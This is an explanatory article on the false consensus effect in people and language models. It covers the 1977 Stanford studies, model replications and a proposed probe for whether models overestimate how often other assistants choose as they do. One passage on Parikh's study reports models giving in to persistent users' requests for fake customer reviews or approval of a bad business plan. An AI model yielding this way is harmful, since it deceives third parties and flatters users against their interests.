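# False consensus in language models: whether models overestimate how often other assistants would choose as they do

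## The false consensus effect in people and how it is measured

The false consensus effect is people's tendency to think their own choice is more common than people who chose differently think it is. They often also overestimate how common it really is. Psychologists named the effect in the 1970s and have measured it many times since. Language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also make choices and can guess what others would choose, so they might make the same error about other AI assistants.

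Suppose a model has to choose between asking a user to clarify a vague request (option X) and answering immediately with a best guess (option Y). It picks X, and when a researcher asks what other assistants would do, it predicts that most of them would pick X too. This prediction may be correct, so it does not by itself show a bias. To test for one, the researcher needs to measure the model's choice, its prediction of other assistants' choices, and the actual choices of a set of other assistants, called the panel.

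Projection means guessing what others would choose based on one's own choice. Such guesses are often correct, so evidence of projection is not by itself evidence of error. Much of the research on people has focused on separating projection from error.

### The original experiments

Katz and Allport noticed in 1931 that students who admitted to more cheating also expected more of it from other students. Ross, Greene and House named the effect in 1977 in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, which reported four studies of Stanford undergraduates.

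In Study 1, 320 students each read one of four short stories, with 80 students per story. In the supermarket story, a man asks a shopper's opinion of the store, reveals that a crew has filmed the reply, and asks for a signed release so that the chain can use it in a commercial. The other stories concerned a class vote between individual and group term papers, a driver's choice to pay or contest a speeding ticket with wrong details, and a referendum on reviving the space program. Students first estimated what percentage of their peers would take each option, then gave their own choice.

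Students who would sign the release thought that 75.6% of their peers would sign, while those who would refuse thought that 57.3% would. The estimates differed in the same direction in the other three stories. Averaged over all four, students who chose the first option estimated its share at 65.7%, and students who chose the alternative estimated it at 48.5%. This difference gave F(1, 312) = 49.1, where F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. If the groups did not differ, a value this large would arise less than once in a thousand times.

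Study 2 used self-descriptions instead of choices. Eighty students placed themselves in one of two categories on 35 items, such as shy or not shy, and estimated the percentage of "college students in general" in each category. Events made one item, about the removal of President Nixon from office, unusable. On 32 of the remaining 34, people in a category thought it more common than people outside it did, though only 11 of the differences were significant beyond the .01 level. The size of the difference varied widely. Supporters of women's liberation thought that 57.3% of students shared their view, while non-supporters estimated 33.4%. For brown eyes, the two estimates were 58.3% and 54.5%. Everyday activities such as playing tennis produced no significant differences.

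People don't have to act on hypothetical choices, so the last two studies compared an imagined request with a real one. In Study 3, 104 students read about an experimenter who asks a volunteer to walk around campus for 30 minutes wearing a sandwich board reading "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". In Study 4, an experimenter made the request in person to 80 students, who believed that they would have to go through with it. The effect appeared in both studies. With the imagined request, students who would agree estimated that 61.4% of people would agree, while those who would refuse estimated that 30.4% would agree (F = 56.2). With the real request, the estimates were 62.2% and 33.0%.

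*False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis in which Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests from 23 studies and found a highly significant effect of moderate size. Mullen and colleagues also examined whether the effect depends on whether people choose before they estimate. According to the self-presentation explanation, people who have already chosen shift their estimate of the norm towards their own conduct in order to look normal, so the effect should be larger when the choice comes first. They found no support for this, and the effects were larger in studies where people estimated first.

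A later experiment, reported in Rubinstein and Salant's *Isn’t everyone like me?* (2016), points the other way. It used a two-player game in which action A pays a safe 30 and action B pays 70 if the opponent picks A but nothing if the opponent also picks B. A player who cares only about money has reason to pick A only if the opponent seems likely to pick B, so the usual theory predicts that choosers of A will expect less A than choosers of B do. Among players who ranked outcomes by their own payoff, the opposite happened. When they chose first, choosers of A expected 60.4% of players to pick A, and choosers of B expected 46.3%. When they stated their belief first, the figures were closer, at 58.7% and 51.0%. Rubinstein and Salant suspect that a question about the opponent prompts more strategic thinking, which would not apply to a supermarket release form. Question order can therefore shift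 the result in either direction in people, and language models have order effects of their own.

### Relative and absolute measures

The figures so far all use the relative measure, which is the mean estimate for X among those who chose X, minus the mean estimate for X among those who did not. If people who chose X think on average that 70% of everyone would choose it, and the rest think that 50% would, the relative measure is 70 − 50 = +20 points. It can be calculated without knowing how many people actually choose X.

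The absolute measure is the estimated share minus the true share. If 60% of people choose X, those who chose it and guessed 70% have an absolute error of 70 − 60 = +10 points. The consensus gap is the same difference for a model's guess about the percentage of other assistants that would choose as it does, with the true share taken from the panel.

Ross and colleagues were careful to define the effect as relative. A man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few people would join him. They claimed only that he sees his choice as less deviant than other people do. He could even underestimate the number of tightrope walkers and still show the effect.

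The two measures are related algebraically. Let *p* be the true share choosing X, *a* the mean guess of that share among those who chose X, and *b* the mean guess among the rest. The first group overestimates its own side by *a* − *p*. The second group guesses 1 − *b* for its own side, whose true share is 1 − *p*, so it overestimates that side by *p* − *b*. The two errors add up to *a* − *b*, which is the relative measure. A positive relative measure therefore guarantees that at least one group overestimates its own support, but it does not show which one, and the other group may well underestimate its own.

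Both took place at Stanford. The table treats the share of participants who made each choice as the true share. Shares and guesses are percentages, and the two measures are in percentage points.

| Choice | True share | Guess by those who made it | Guess by the rest | Relative measure | Absolute measure, those who made it | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the release | 66 | 75.6 | 57.3 | +18.3 | +9.6 | 17.7 |
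| Individual term paper | 80 | 67.4 | 45.9 | +21.5 | −12.6 | 16.5 |
| Pay the speeding fine | 46 | 71.8 | 51.7 | +20.1 | +25.8 | 12.8 |
| Vote for space cutback | 40 | 47.9 | 39.0 | +8.9 | +7.9 | 4.9 |
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (imagined) | 53 | 64.6 | 31.2 | +33.4 | +11.6 | 33.3 |
| Wear "Repent" (imagined) | 51 | 58.3 | 29.7 | +28.6 | +7.3 | 23.5 |
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (real) | 70 | 60.8 | 43.3 | +17.5 | −9.2 | 4.0 |
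| Wear "Repent" (real) | 50 | 63.5 | 23.3 | +40.2 | +13.5 | 34.1 |

When the experimenter asked students to wear the real "Eat at Joe's" board, 70% agreed. Those who agreed guessed that 60.8% would, so they underestimated how common their choice was. Those who refused guessed that 56.7% would refuse, 26.7 points more than the 30% who did. The relative measure is positive only because of the refusers' overestimate. The term-paper vote shows the same pattern.

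The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If everyone guesses that 80% of people choose X, regardless of their own choice, and the true share is 60%, the relative measure is zero even though those who chose X overestimate their support by 20 percentage points. Nothing suggests that their own choice contributed to this error.

The relative measure requires respondents on both sides of an item, so it cannot be used to test a single language model with a settled preference. The absolute measure works for one model but depends entirely on a reliable estimate of the true share.

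### When projection is rational

Two groups that give different estimates for the same population cannot both be accurate, and early researchers took this as a sign of faulty reasoning. The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that people with different evidence should give different estimates, and that one's own choice is evidence. Dawes (1999) later explained this using correlation. Overall frequencies correlate with individual outcomes, and correlation is symmetric, so a single outcome is evidence about the frequency.

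Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, illustrate the calculation with an urn of 100 chips, each red or blue. Every number of blue chips from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so each of the 101 possibilities has a probability of about .0099, and the overall chance of drawing blue is 1/2. Someone then draws one blue chip. Bayes's rule multiplies the probability of each possibility by the chance of drawing blue if it were true, then divides by the overall chance of 1/2. The probability that the urn held 80 blue chips rises from .0099 to .0158, and the probability that it held none falls to zero. The average blue share, weighted by the new probabilities, is .67.

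For a very large population, the sum becomes an integral. The uniform prior has density 1 for every share *p* between 0 and 1. One observation of X changes the density to 2*p*, so the expected share is the integral of 2*p*², which is 2/3. In general, *k* observations of X in a sample of *n* give an expected share of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The expected share is 3/4 after two observations of X out of two and 4/5 after three out of three, so the first observation moves the estimate most.

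A person who knows nothing else about the population, and who regards their own choice as one random draw from it, should therefore guess that 2/3 of people would choose X if they chose X themselves, and 1/3 if they chose the alternative. Two groups of rational people would then differ by 33 points on the relative measure. The average in Study 1 was about 17 points, and the sandwich-board averages were about 31 and 29. By this standard, most of the original results show no excess projection.

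The absolute measure works better here, provided that it covers a fair range of items. Under the same uniform prior, a randomly chosen person agrees on average with two thirds of the population, so someone who always guesses 2/3 for their own side has an average error of zero. The guess can still be wrong on single items. If 30% choose X, those who chose it and guess 67% are 37 points too high, while the majority, who also guess 67% for their own side, are 3 points too low. A researcher who tested only people in the minority would find a large false consensus effect even though those people reasoned sensibly.

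### Whether people project too much

Dawes showed that some projection is justified, but not that people project for that reason or by the right amount. Krueger and Clement tested this by giving people better evidence than their own choice and checking whether that choice then influenced their estimates less.

Krueger and Clement needed a measure that would not classify sound inference as false consensus. For each person, they subtracted the true share of people endorsing each item from the person's estimate, then correlated these errors across items with whether the person had endorsed each one. A positive correlation means that the person overestimates support for the items they endorse relative to the ones they do not. Krueger and Clement called this the truly false consensus effect.

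In their first experiment, 122 Brown University undergraduates agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality inventory and then estimated how many people in general would agree with each. Some read an explanation of the bias beforehand, some saw the true percentage after each estimate, some had both, and some had neither. On all 40 statements, those who agreed gave a higher mean estimate than those who disagreed. The correlation between endorsements and estimates averaged .35, and the correlation between endorsements and errors in the estimates, a stricter measure, averaged .16. Neither the explanation nor the feedback reduced either correlation, although feedback made the estimates more accurate overall.

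The excess was real but modest, and projection accounted for what little the students got right about the ranking of the statements. Their estimates correlated only .07 with the true percentages, and the correlation fell to .01 once Krueger and Clement controlled statistically for the students' own answers.

The second experiment compared the influence of a person's own answer with that of someone else's. Ninety-seven students responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", learned how one randomly selected person had supposedly responded, and estimated what percentage of people would agree. The two answers were equally good evidence, but the student's own answer shifted the estimate by 21.2 points and the other person's by 9.5. The students expected the stranger to show the bias too, predicting a higher estimate from someone who had agreed with the statement than from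 someone who had not.

In the third experiment, 222 students read about the Stanford sandwich-board study and estimated how many participants had agreed to wear the sign. They estimated again after imagining that they had met one participant who had agreed, then three, then 20. At the start, students who would have worn the sign gave estimates 19.76 points higher than students who would not. After they imagined 20 participants who had all agreed, the gap was still 14.89 points. By the urn formula, one refusal among 20 observations should lower the estimate from 21/22 to 20/22, or by 4.55 points.

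Another 97 students did the same exercise with chips from an urn, and after one blue chip three quarters of them left their estimate at 50%. People who give a single chip no weight are unlikely to be applying Bayes's rule when they give their own choice so much. The students may have had reason to distrust 20 imaginary strangers, and so to rely more on their own choice, but that explains the second experiment less well, because it compared one person with one other person. Dawes's point holds for someone with no other evidence, but Krueger and Clement's results show that people still rely on their own choice when they have other evidence.

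### False uniqueness

People also make the opposite error, called false uniqueness, usually about conduct that reflects well on them. Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect* describes it as underestimating how many others share one's abilities, talents and desirable behaviors. If 80% of a class gives to charity and the donors guess 60%, their absolute measure is −20 points.

The result again depends on the choice of measure. If the non-donors in that class guess 50%, the relative measure is +10, and the same donors appear to show false consensus. Most studies use the relative measure and count only a negative value as false uniqueness, according to *False Consensus About False Consensus* (Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp, 2013).

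Their own experiment showed that the wording of the question can turn one effect into the other. They asked 104 online participants about ten characteristics, such as having lacked money for food in the past year. For each characteristic, participants estimated the percentage of people who had it, the percentage who did not, or both. People who had lacked money for food showed false uniqueness when they estimated only how many others had, but false consensus when they estimated how many had not or gave both percentages.

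Galesic and colleagues attribute the reversal to memory. People search their circle of acquaintances for examples of whichever group the question names, and recall only some. Suppose half of a person's acquaintances have a characteristic, and the person recalls 80% of the relevant cases. The person will answer 40% whether asked how many people have the characteristic or how many lack it. The second answer implies that 60% have it, so the wording alone moves the estimate by 20 points. This is about as much as a student's own choice moved it in most of the Stanford stories.

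## Models guessing what people would choose

Researchers can run the Stanford experiment on a language model almost unchanged, because a model can read a short story and answer with a percentage. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave the four 1977 stories to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model played a student and guessed what other students would do. They published the study at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025, but they ran the models between February and June 2024, and newer models have since replaced all four.

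### The Stanford stories with a supplied choice

Choi and colleagues gave the model a name, a gender and a nationality, and told it that it was an undergraduate. They used 40 such characters, ten for each combination of man or woman and Korean or European American. The model then read a story that ended by asking which option it would take. The researchers filled in one of the options themselves, as if the model had chosen it, then asked what percentage of "your peers" would take each. Every character went through every story twice, once with each option filled in, for a total of 320 queries per model.

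The researchers supplied the choice because the models' own choices hardly varied. When free to choose, all 40 characters picked the same option in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story. For example, GPT-4 always signed the supermarket's release, while Claude 3 always refused. The relative measure can only be calculated when some characters make each choice, so free choice would have left only four combinations to test.

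Supplying the choice isolates its effect better than the human design does, because the same model plays the same character and only the recorded choice changes. Students who sign a release may differ from students who refuse in many other ways that also affect their estimates. But the recorded choice is not the model's own, and GPT-4 never chose "not sign" when it was free to decide.

Choi and colleagues also tried to keep out other biases. In an earlier medical test, Schmidgall and colleagues told each model what most of its colleagues believed, which could produce conformity instead of false consensus. Choi's team therefore left other people's opinions out of its prompts. It also did not ask for reasons, and it balanced the characters by culture and gender.

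The table gives the mean estimate for the first option, in percent, when the model's recorded choice was that option and when it was the alternative. The difference between the two means, in brackets, is the relative measure. The last column gives the 1977 students' results.

| First option | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual term paper | 60.0, 59.7 (+0.3) | 60.0, 40.0 (+20.0) | 60.3, 49.0 (+11.3) | 60.9, 60.0 (+0.9) | 67.4, 45.9 (+21.5) |
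| Sign the release | 60.3, 52.0 (+8.3) | 61.0, 35.5 (+25.5) | 70.0, 69.0 (+1.0) | 76.3, 35.8 (+40.5) | 75.6, 57.3 (+18.3) |
| Pay the speeding fine | 62.5, 60.0 (+2.5) | 70.0, 70.0 (0.0) | 70.0, 70.0 (0.0) | 65.8, 56.5 (+9.3) | 71.8, 51.7 (+20.1) |
| Vote for space cutback | 60.0, 40.0 (+20.0) | 60.0, 50.9 (+9.1) | 61.3, 43.5 (+17.8) | 42.9, 39.6 (+3.3) | 47.9, 39.0 (+8.9) |

Twelve of the 16 differences were statistically significant, and none was negative. The differences averaged 10.6 points, compared with 17.2 for the students. Choi and colleagues conclude that models show the effect, though generally less strongly than people. But the human estimates they print for the space vote, 65.7 and 48.5, are the 1977 averages over all four stories. With the correct figures, three of the four models showed a larger difference on that vote than the students did.

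The effect also varied widely between stories. Mixtral's difference was 40.5 points in the release story and 0.9 in the term paper story. Choi and colleagues suspect that safety training pushed the models towards paying the fine in the speeding story, since contesting a charge might look like defying the law, but they did not test this.

The urn calculation allows a difference of up to 33 points, so a positive difference alone does not show that a model projected too much. Only Mixtral's estimates for the release differ by more than that. The study did not compare the estimates with a true share, so it has no absolute measure of overestimation.

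As a check, Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with free choices in the four cases where a model had picked both options. The difference was significant in two cases, both on the space vote, at 20.0 points for GPT-4 and 20.5 for LLaMA 2. It was 1.0 point for Claude 3 on the speeding fine and 0.3 for Mixtral on the term paper. Choi and colleagues take these results as confirmation, but the evidence is fairly weak because both significant differences come from the same story.

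### Changing the prompt

The second study tested whether the effect depends on what the model reads or writes before it estimates. In one set of conditions, Choi and colleagues inserted a short text after the recorded choice: reasons for that choice, reasons for the opposite choice, or an irrelevant passage about unicorns riding a rainbow to an ice cream party. The results for the supermarket story, in percentage points on the relative measure, were:

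| Model | No added text | Supporting reasons | Opposing reasons | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +8.3 | +20.0 | −9.5 | +19.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +25.5 | +29.0 | −29.5 | +27.7 |
| LLaMA 2 | +1.0 | +20.0 | −3.3 | +37.0 |
| Mixtral | +40.5 | +47.9 | −33.0 | +40.0 |

Choi and colleagues say that opposing reasons reduce the effect, but in this story they reversed it. The opposing text was in the first person, so a model whose recorded choice was to sign then read what looked like its own explanation for not signing. Its estimate followed the explanation. For Claude 3, the reversed difference is 29.5 points, larger than the original 25.5. This suggests that the estimates depend on which option the most recent text favors, not on a lasting preference.

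It is harder to explain why the unicorns raised LLaMA 2's difference from 1.0 to 37.0 points, since they have nothing to do with supermarkets or students. A single prompt is evidently a poor basis for judging how much a model projects its own choices onto others.

Another set of conditions varied the reasoning. The model answered directly, gave reasons with its estimate, reasoned before estimating, or reasoned and then reconsidered its reasoning. Deeper reasoning often reduced the difference, but not reliably. Reasoning before estimating cut GPT-4's difference on the space vote from 20.0 points to 0.3. Reconsidering cut Claude 3's difference on the release from 25.5 points to 2.3, but it raised GPT-4's on the same story from 8.3 to 24.5.

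### Rebuilding the experiment in HumanStudy-Bench

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can stand in for human participants, so a model does well if it reproduces what people did, biases included. The benchmark, first posted in February 2026, rebuilds 12 published experiments, one of which is the 1977 study.

Liu and colleagues rebuilt three of the original study's four parts and left out the face-to-face request to wear a sandwich board. For the four stories, each simulated participant chose an option, estimated how many peers would choose each option, and rated the personality of a typical person who would choose each one, as the students had. The self-description part kept its 35 items. The imagined sandwich-board request kept both signs, and participants again made a choice, an estimate and personality ratings. Unlike the simulated participants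 in Choi and colleagues' study, these made their own choices. Liu and colleagues used a sampling setting that lets answers vary, but a model with a strong preference could still choose the same option on an item almost every time.

The study tested ten models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Next 80B, two open-weight models from OpenAI and two from Mistral. Each ran in four conditions: with no identity; with an instruction to act as a human participant; with an age, gender and education; and with a full life story.

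The main score measures whether the simulated data support the same conclusion as the human data. For each statistical test, Liu and colleagues convert the human evidence into a probability π_h that the effect exists in people, and the simulated evidence into a probability π_a that it exists in the model's answers. The basic score is

π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a),

which is the probability that both have the effect or both lack it. If the human evidence is strong, at 0.99, and the simulated evidence is weak, at 0.10, the score is 0.099 + 0.009, or about 0.11. The version they implemented also counts an effect in the wrong direction as disagreement.

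The match with people was poor overall. Liu and colleagues group false consensus with studies of anchoring, framing and representativeness, and average the scores. Single models averaged from 0.02 for Mistral Small Creative to 0.67 for Mistral Nemo, both instructed to act as a human participant. In a later version of the benchmark, with one model replaced, the mean for the group was 0.384. Effect sizes matched even less well. The best agreement across all 12 experiments was 0.265, compared with about 0.93 for an ideal human replication. An average over four biases cannot show how well any model reproduced false consensus, so these results neither confirm nor contradict those of Choi and colleagues.

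### Memorized results and repeated samples

The 1977 experiment is in psychology textbooks, including the open online one by Zubrod and colleagues, so models' training data very probably included it. A model that has learned how the students answered could give a higher estimate when it plays a student who signed. That would be an accurate imitation of a biased person, and would be little evidence of how the model estimates when answering as itself.

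Some of Choi and colleagues' results look like imitation of this kind. In Choi and Cha's 2019 study of people, the relative measure for the supermarket story was 39.3 points among Koreans and 8.9 among Americans. GPT-4's was 15.5 points when it played Koreans and 1.0 when it played Americans, and Claude 3's was 31.0 and 20.0. But simple recall of the published result would not explain why Claude 3 and LLaMA 2 showed no effect for the speeding fine, where the students' difference was 20.1 points.

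Liu and colleagues tested for memorization directly, but on two other experiments: Knobe's study, which found that people call a harmful side effect intentional more often than a helpful one, and an investment game that measures trust. Rewording the materials or removing names lowered the score by at most 5.2 percentage points. When asked to identify the source, DeepSeek V3.2 recognized Knobe's study in every run and an open-weight OpenAI model recognized it in only 5% of runs, yet both reproduced its results almost perfectly. Both models usually recognized the trust game but failed to reproduce its results, scoring 0.293 and 0.353.

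Recognizing an experiment is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to produce a human-like result. But the reworded versions kept each experiment's structure, quantities and response options, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier exposure could still affect the answers. A better test of false consensus would use new choices whose popularity nobody has published.

Another problem is that the 40 simulated participants are not independent, because one model produces all their answers. Choi and colleagues also set the models to give their most probable answer each time, so the answers vary mainly because the characters' descriptions differ. For LLaMA 2 and the release, the one-point difference is significant at the .05 level, but the test statistic shows that it comes from just four of the 40 characters giving a lower estimate. More characters would make such a result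 more significant without adding evidence about any other model. The study tested four models, too few to support a finding about language models in general.

Even a perfect replication would not show whether models overestimate how often other assistants would choose as they do. Models are trained on a great deal of text about what people do, so a model can estimate how many students would sign a release without considering its own choice. It may have much less information about what other assistants would do.

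### People guessing a chatbot's choices

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) ran the reverse experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asking people to guess what an AI model would choose. They also measured the model's actual choices to check the guesses.

In January 2025, He and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform. Participants first made nine decisions with tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They then predicted the average answer of an AI chatbot making the same decisions on behalf of a human user, and were shown its exact instructions. A prediction within 10% of the true average earned 100 tokens. Participants did not know that the chatbot was GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. It answered without reasoning first, and the researchers calculated its average from the probabilities it gave to each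 possible answer.

Some decisions involved risk or waiting, and several involved choosing how many tokens to give a stranger. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the guessing game, the player whose guess is closest to two thirds of the average guess wins.

| Decision | People's choice | People's prediction | GPT-4o's choice | Relative accuracy | Slope |
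|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.154 | 0.368 |
| Bet from 200 tokens, better odds | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.161 | 0.442 |
| Tokens wanted in 60 days instead of 150 in 30 | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.145 | 0.459 |
| Give from 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.204 | 0.347 |
| Give from 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.161 | 0.435 |
| Give from 100, gift doubled | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.105 | 0.493 |
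| Give from 100, gift halved | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.170 | 0.383 |
| Cooperate in prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.130 | 0.149 |
| Number in guessing game | 50.6 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.078 | 0.401 |

Relative accuracy is 1 if the average prediction equals GPT-4o's average choice and 0 if it equals the average human choice. Relative accuracy never rose above 0.204, so participants as a group expected GPT-4o to choose much like people do.

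The slope measures projection by individuals. A slope of 0.347 means that participants who gave ten more tokens predicted, on average, that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. All nine slopes were positive and significant at the 1% level.

For the prisoner's dilemma, the slope converts directly into the relative measure. People who cooperated predicted that GPT-4o would cooperate about 57.5% of the time, and people who defected predicted about 42.6%, a difference of 14.9 points. GPT-4o actually cooperated 10.1% of the time. Cooperators therefore overestimated how often it would choose as they did by about 47 points, while defectors underestimated this by about 33. Both groups projected their own choices onto GPT-4o, but only the cooperators had a positive consensus gap.

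Participants might have just repeated their earlier answers, so He and colleagues also asked them to predict giving from 200 tokens, a decision they had not made themselves. The amount people had given from 100 tokens explained 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their bets explained less than 4%. People seem to have projected their general level of generosity, not just repeated a number they remembered.

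People who used generative AI at least two days a week projected their own choices onto the model about as much as other people did, and their predictions were no more accurate. He and colleagues also compared the same predictions with the choices of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Most were still closer to human choices than to the model's, though a few were not. The size of the error depended partly on the model, since predictions generally fitted the smaller models better than the larger ones.

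## Asking a model what other assistants would choose

Because He and colleagues had also measured GPT-4o's choices, they could check people's guesses about them. The same check works when a language model guesses and the true answer comes from the choices of a panel of other assistants. The main tool, the projection probe, compares a model's prediction of what other assistants would choose with the model's own choice. A related tool, the self-prediction probe, compares a model's prediction of its own choice with what it does when given the task.

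### The two probes

Suppose a user attaches a document with several tables and writes "Fix the table." An assistant can ask which table the user means (option X) or fix the one that looks most broken (option Y). A full test uses this case in four ways.

| Measurement | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Own choice | Gives the model the document and the request, and records whether it does X or Y |
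| Self-prediction | Describes the case in a new conversation and asks, "Which would you do, X or Y?" |
| Guess about others | Describes the case in a new conversation and asks, "Which would most other AI assistants do, X or Y?" |
| Others' choices | Gives the document and the request to every model in the panel, and records what each one does |

The conversations need to be separate because a model that can see its earlier choice may repeat it. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, estimates tended to follow whichever option the latest text supported. Models' answers also vary between runs, so the researcher repeats each question and takes the most common answer.

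Recent studies word the self-prediction probe in several ways. One prompt in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what models say about themselves, describes two situations and asks the model in which one it is more likely to take a given action. Another shows the model the exact test item and asks, for example, for the probability that it will take the action. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a study of introspection in models, presents an ethical dilemma with two possible actions and asks the model to predict the probabilities it would give to each action after reasoning step by step. The model is told to "Focus on your specific biases and tendencies as an AI model."

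Replacing "you" with "other AI assistants" turns most of these questions into projection probes. The instruction about the model's own tendencies would have to be removed, since it could cause the projection that the probe is meant to detect.

A model's prediction of its own choice can't substitute for the choice itself. Suppose a model predicts that it and most other assistants would ask which table the user means, but then fixes a table without asking. A researcher who recorded only the predictions would count the model's choice as matching its guess about others, when it didn't. How often this happens depends on how accurately models predict their own choices.

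A match between a model's own choice and its guess about other assistants doesn't show how the model reached that guess. The model may have used its own choice as evidence about others, or it may have ignored the words "other AI assistants" and just given its own choice again. One way to check is to name a different group in the question and see whether the answer changes.

### Which assistants count as "other"

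Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, varied the opponents in the guessing game that He and colleagues used, where the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 30 should guess 20, and if all players expect each other to keep reasoning this way, the guesses fall to 0. Kim tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were available in October 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. Each model played 50 games against "humans", 50 against "other AI models" and 50 against "AI models like you".

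For 21 of the models, the guesses clearly depended on the opponent. Their mean guess was 19.0 against humans, 5.4 against other AI models and 3.7 against AI models like themselves. Changing "humans" to "other AI models" had a much larger effect than adding "like you". Four of the remaining seven models, all older or smaller, had the same median guess in all three conditions.

Kim concludes that the 21 models are self-aware and regard themselves as more rational than other AIs. The data don't establish this, since a model could have learned that AI players tend to give the textbook answer of 0. But the results do show that many models change their answers depending on which group the question names.

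Kim's figures also allow a rough check of the models' expectations of each other. When playing against "other AI models", 13 of the 28 had a median guess of 0, which is the best guess only if nearly all the others guess close to 0. The average across all 28 was about 9, which would make the winning number about 6. The models that guessed 0 acted as if other models would do the same, but many guessed higher.

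This is poor evidence of projection, though it resembles false consensus. A player's choice in this game depends on what it expects others to do, so the two will match even if the player never uses its own choice to predict theirs. The choice between asking about a table and fixing one is a better test item because it doesn't depend on other assistants.

The true share of assistants that make a given choice depends on whether "other assistants" means copies of the same model, other models from the same company, or all chatbots. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested models with scripted conversations in which a user keeps pushing over four turns for something such as fake customer reviews or approval of a bad business plan. In the second set of conversations, run on 58 models, the models gave in 34% of the time overall. The rate was 7% for Anthropic's models, 38% for OpenAI's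 and 58% for Meta's.

Parikh did not ask the models about each other, but suppose a Claude model that held its position guessed that 93% of other assistants would too. If the question was about Anthropic's models, the guess would be exactly right. If it was about the whole panel, where 66% held, the consensus gap would be +27 points. For Meta's models, where 42% held, it would be +51. The same guess can therefore look accurate or badly biased depending on which assistants the question covers.

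Copies of a model are a special case because they tend to agree. In Parikh's second set, two runs of the same model on the same scene had the same outcome 92% of the time. A model that predicts its copies will choose as it does is mostly right, so including copies in the panel makes false consensus harder to detect. The panel should match the group named in the question and exclude the model being tested, because its own choices would raise the measured agreement.

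### A majority or a percentage

In a forced-choice probe, researchers ask a model which option most other assistants would choose. The match rate is the share of items on which the model's prediction is the same as its own choice. Actual agreement is the share of items on which the panel's majority makes the same choice as the model. The consensus gap is the match rate minus actual agreement.

In a percentage probe, the model estimates what percentage of assistants would choose each option. The consensus gap from this probe is the absolute measure from the human studies. The estimates show how large a majority the model expects, whereas a forced choice would record both 51% and 99% as "most would choose X."

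Forced choice also works poorly when the panel is closely divided. If 51% choose Y, a model that says "most would choose X" is wrong by only a small margin. The researcher can set a minimum majority in advance, such as two thirds, and exclude items that fall below it. Asking for percentages avoids this problem, but the answers depend on how well the model uses numbers. They may also depend on which option the question names, as Galesic and colleagues found with people.

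*Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (2021) describes a convenient grid for organizing replies from people who give their own answer and predict what others will answer. The grid has one row for each answer and one column for each predicted answer, so the two match in replies on the diagonal. If every respondent is also a member of the panel, the row totals give the true share for each answer, and the grid holds all three measurements.

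Suppose ten models answer one question. Seven choose X and predict X, two choose Y and predict Y, and one chooses Y and predicts X. Nine of the ten models predict the same answer they chose, so the match rate is 90%. But the two models that predicted Y were wrong, because most of the panel chose X.

### A worked example with 100 items

In this invented example, a researcher gives a model and a panel 100 items with two options each. The model agrees with the panel's majority on 70 items, so actual agreement is 70%, and the other 30 are minority items. In the projection probe, the model guesses that most other assistants share its choice on 85 items, so its match rate is 85% and its consensus gap is 85 − 70 = +15 points.

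The match rate alone would not show whether the model was biased. If actual agreement had been 85%, a model that guessed perfectly would also have had a match rate of 85%. If actual agreement had been 95%, a match rate of 85% would mean that the model underestimated how often others choose as it does.

Suppose the model guesses correctly on all 70 items where it agrees with the majority. Those items account for 70 of its 85 matches. The other 15 matches must come from the 30 minority items, where every match is an error because most of the panel chose the other option. The model is therefore wrong on 15 of those 30, an error rate of 50%.

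Only minority items, where a model's own choice differs from the majority's, can show whether the model knows what other assistants choose or assumes they choose as it does. When the model agrees with the majority, it guesses correctly either way.

The gap can also be calculated from two kinds of error. Let *f* be the number of minority items on which the model wrongly guesses that others share its choice. Let *m* be the number of other items on which it wrongly guesses that they don't. With *N* items in total,

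consensus gap = (*f* − *m*) / *N*.

In the example, *f* is 15 and *m* is 0, so the gap is 15/100. But different combinations of errors can produce the same gap, as these invented models show. All of them agree with the majority on 70 items.

| Model | Matches on 70 majority items | Matches on 30 minority items | Match rate | Gap (points) | Error rate on minority items | Correct guesses out of 100 |
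|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 70 | 15 | 85% | +15 | 50% | 85 |
| Poor guesser, same gap | 55 | 30 | 85% | +15 | 100% | 55 |
| Always guesses its own choice | 70 | 30 | 100% | +30 | 100% | 70 |
| Poor guesser, no gap | 40 | 30 | 70% | 0 | 100% | 40 |
| Coin flipper | 35 | 15 | 50% | −20 | 50% | 50 |
| Perfect guesser | 70 | 0 | 70% | 0 | 0% | 100 |

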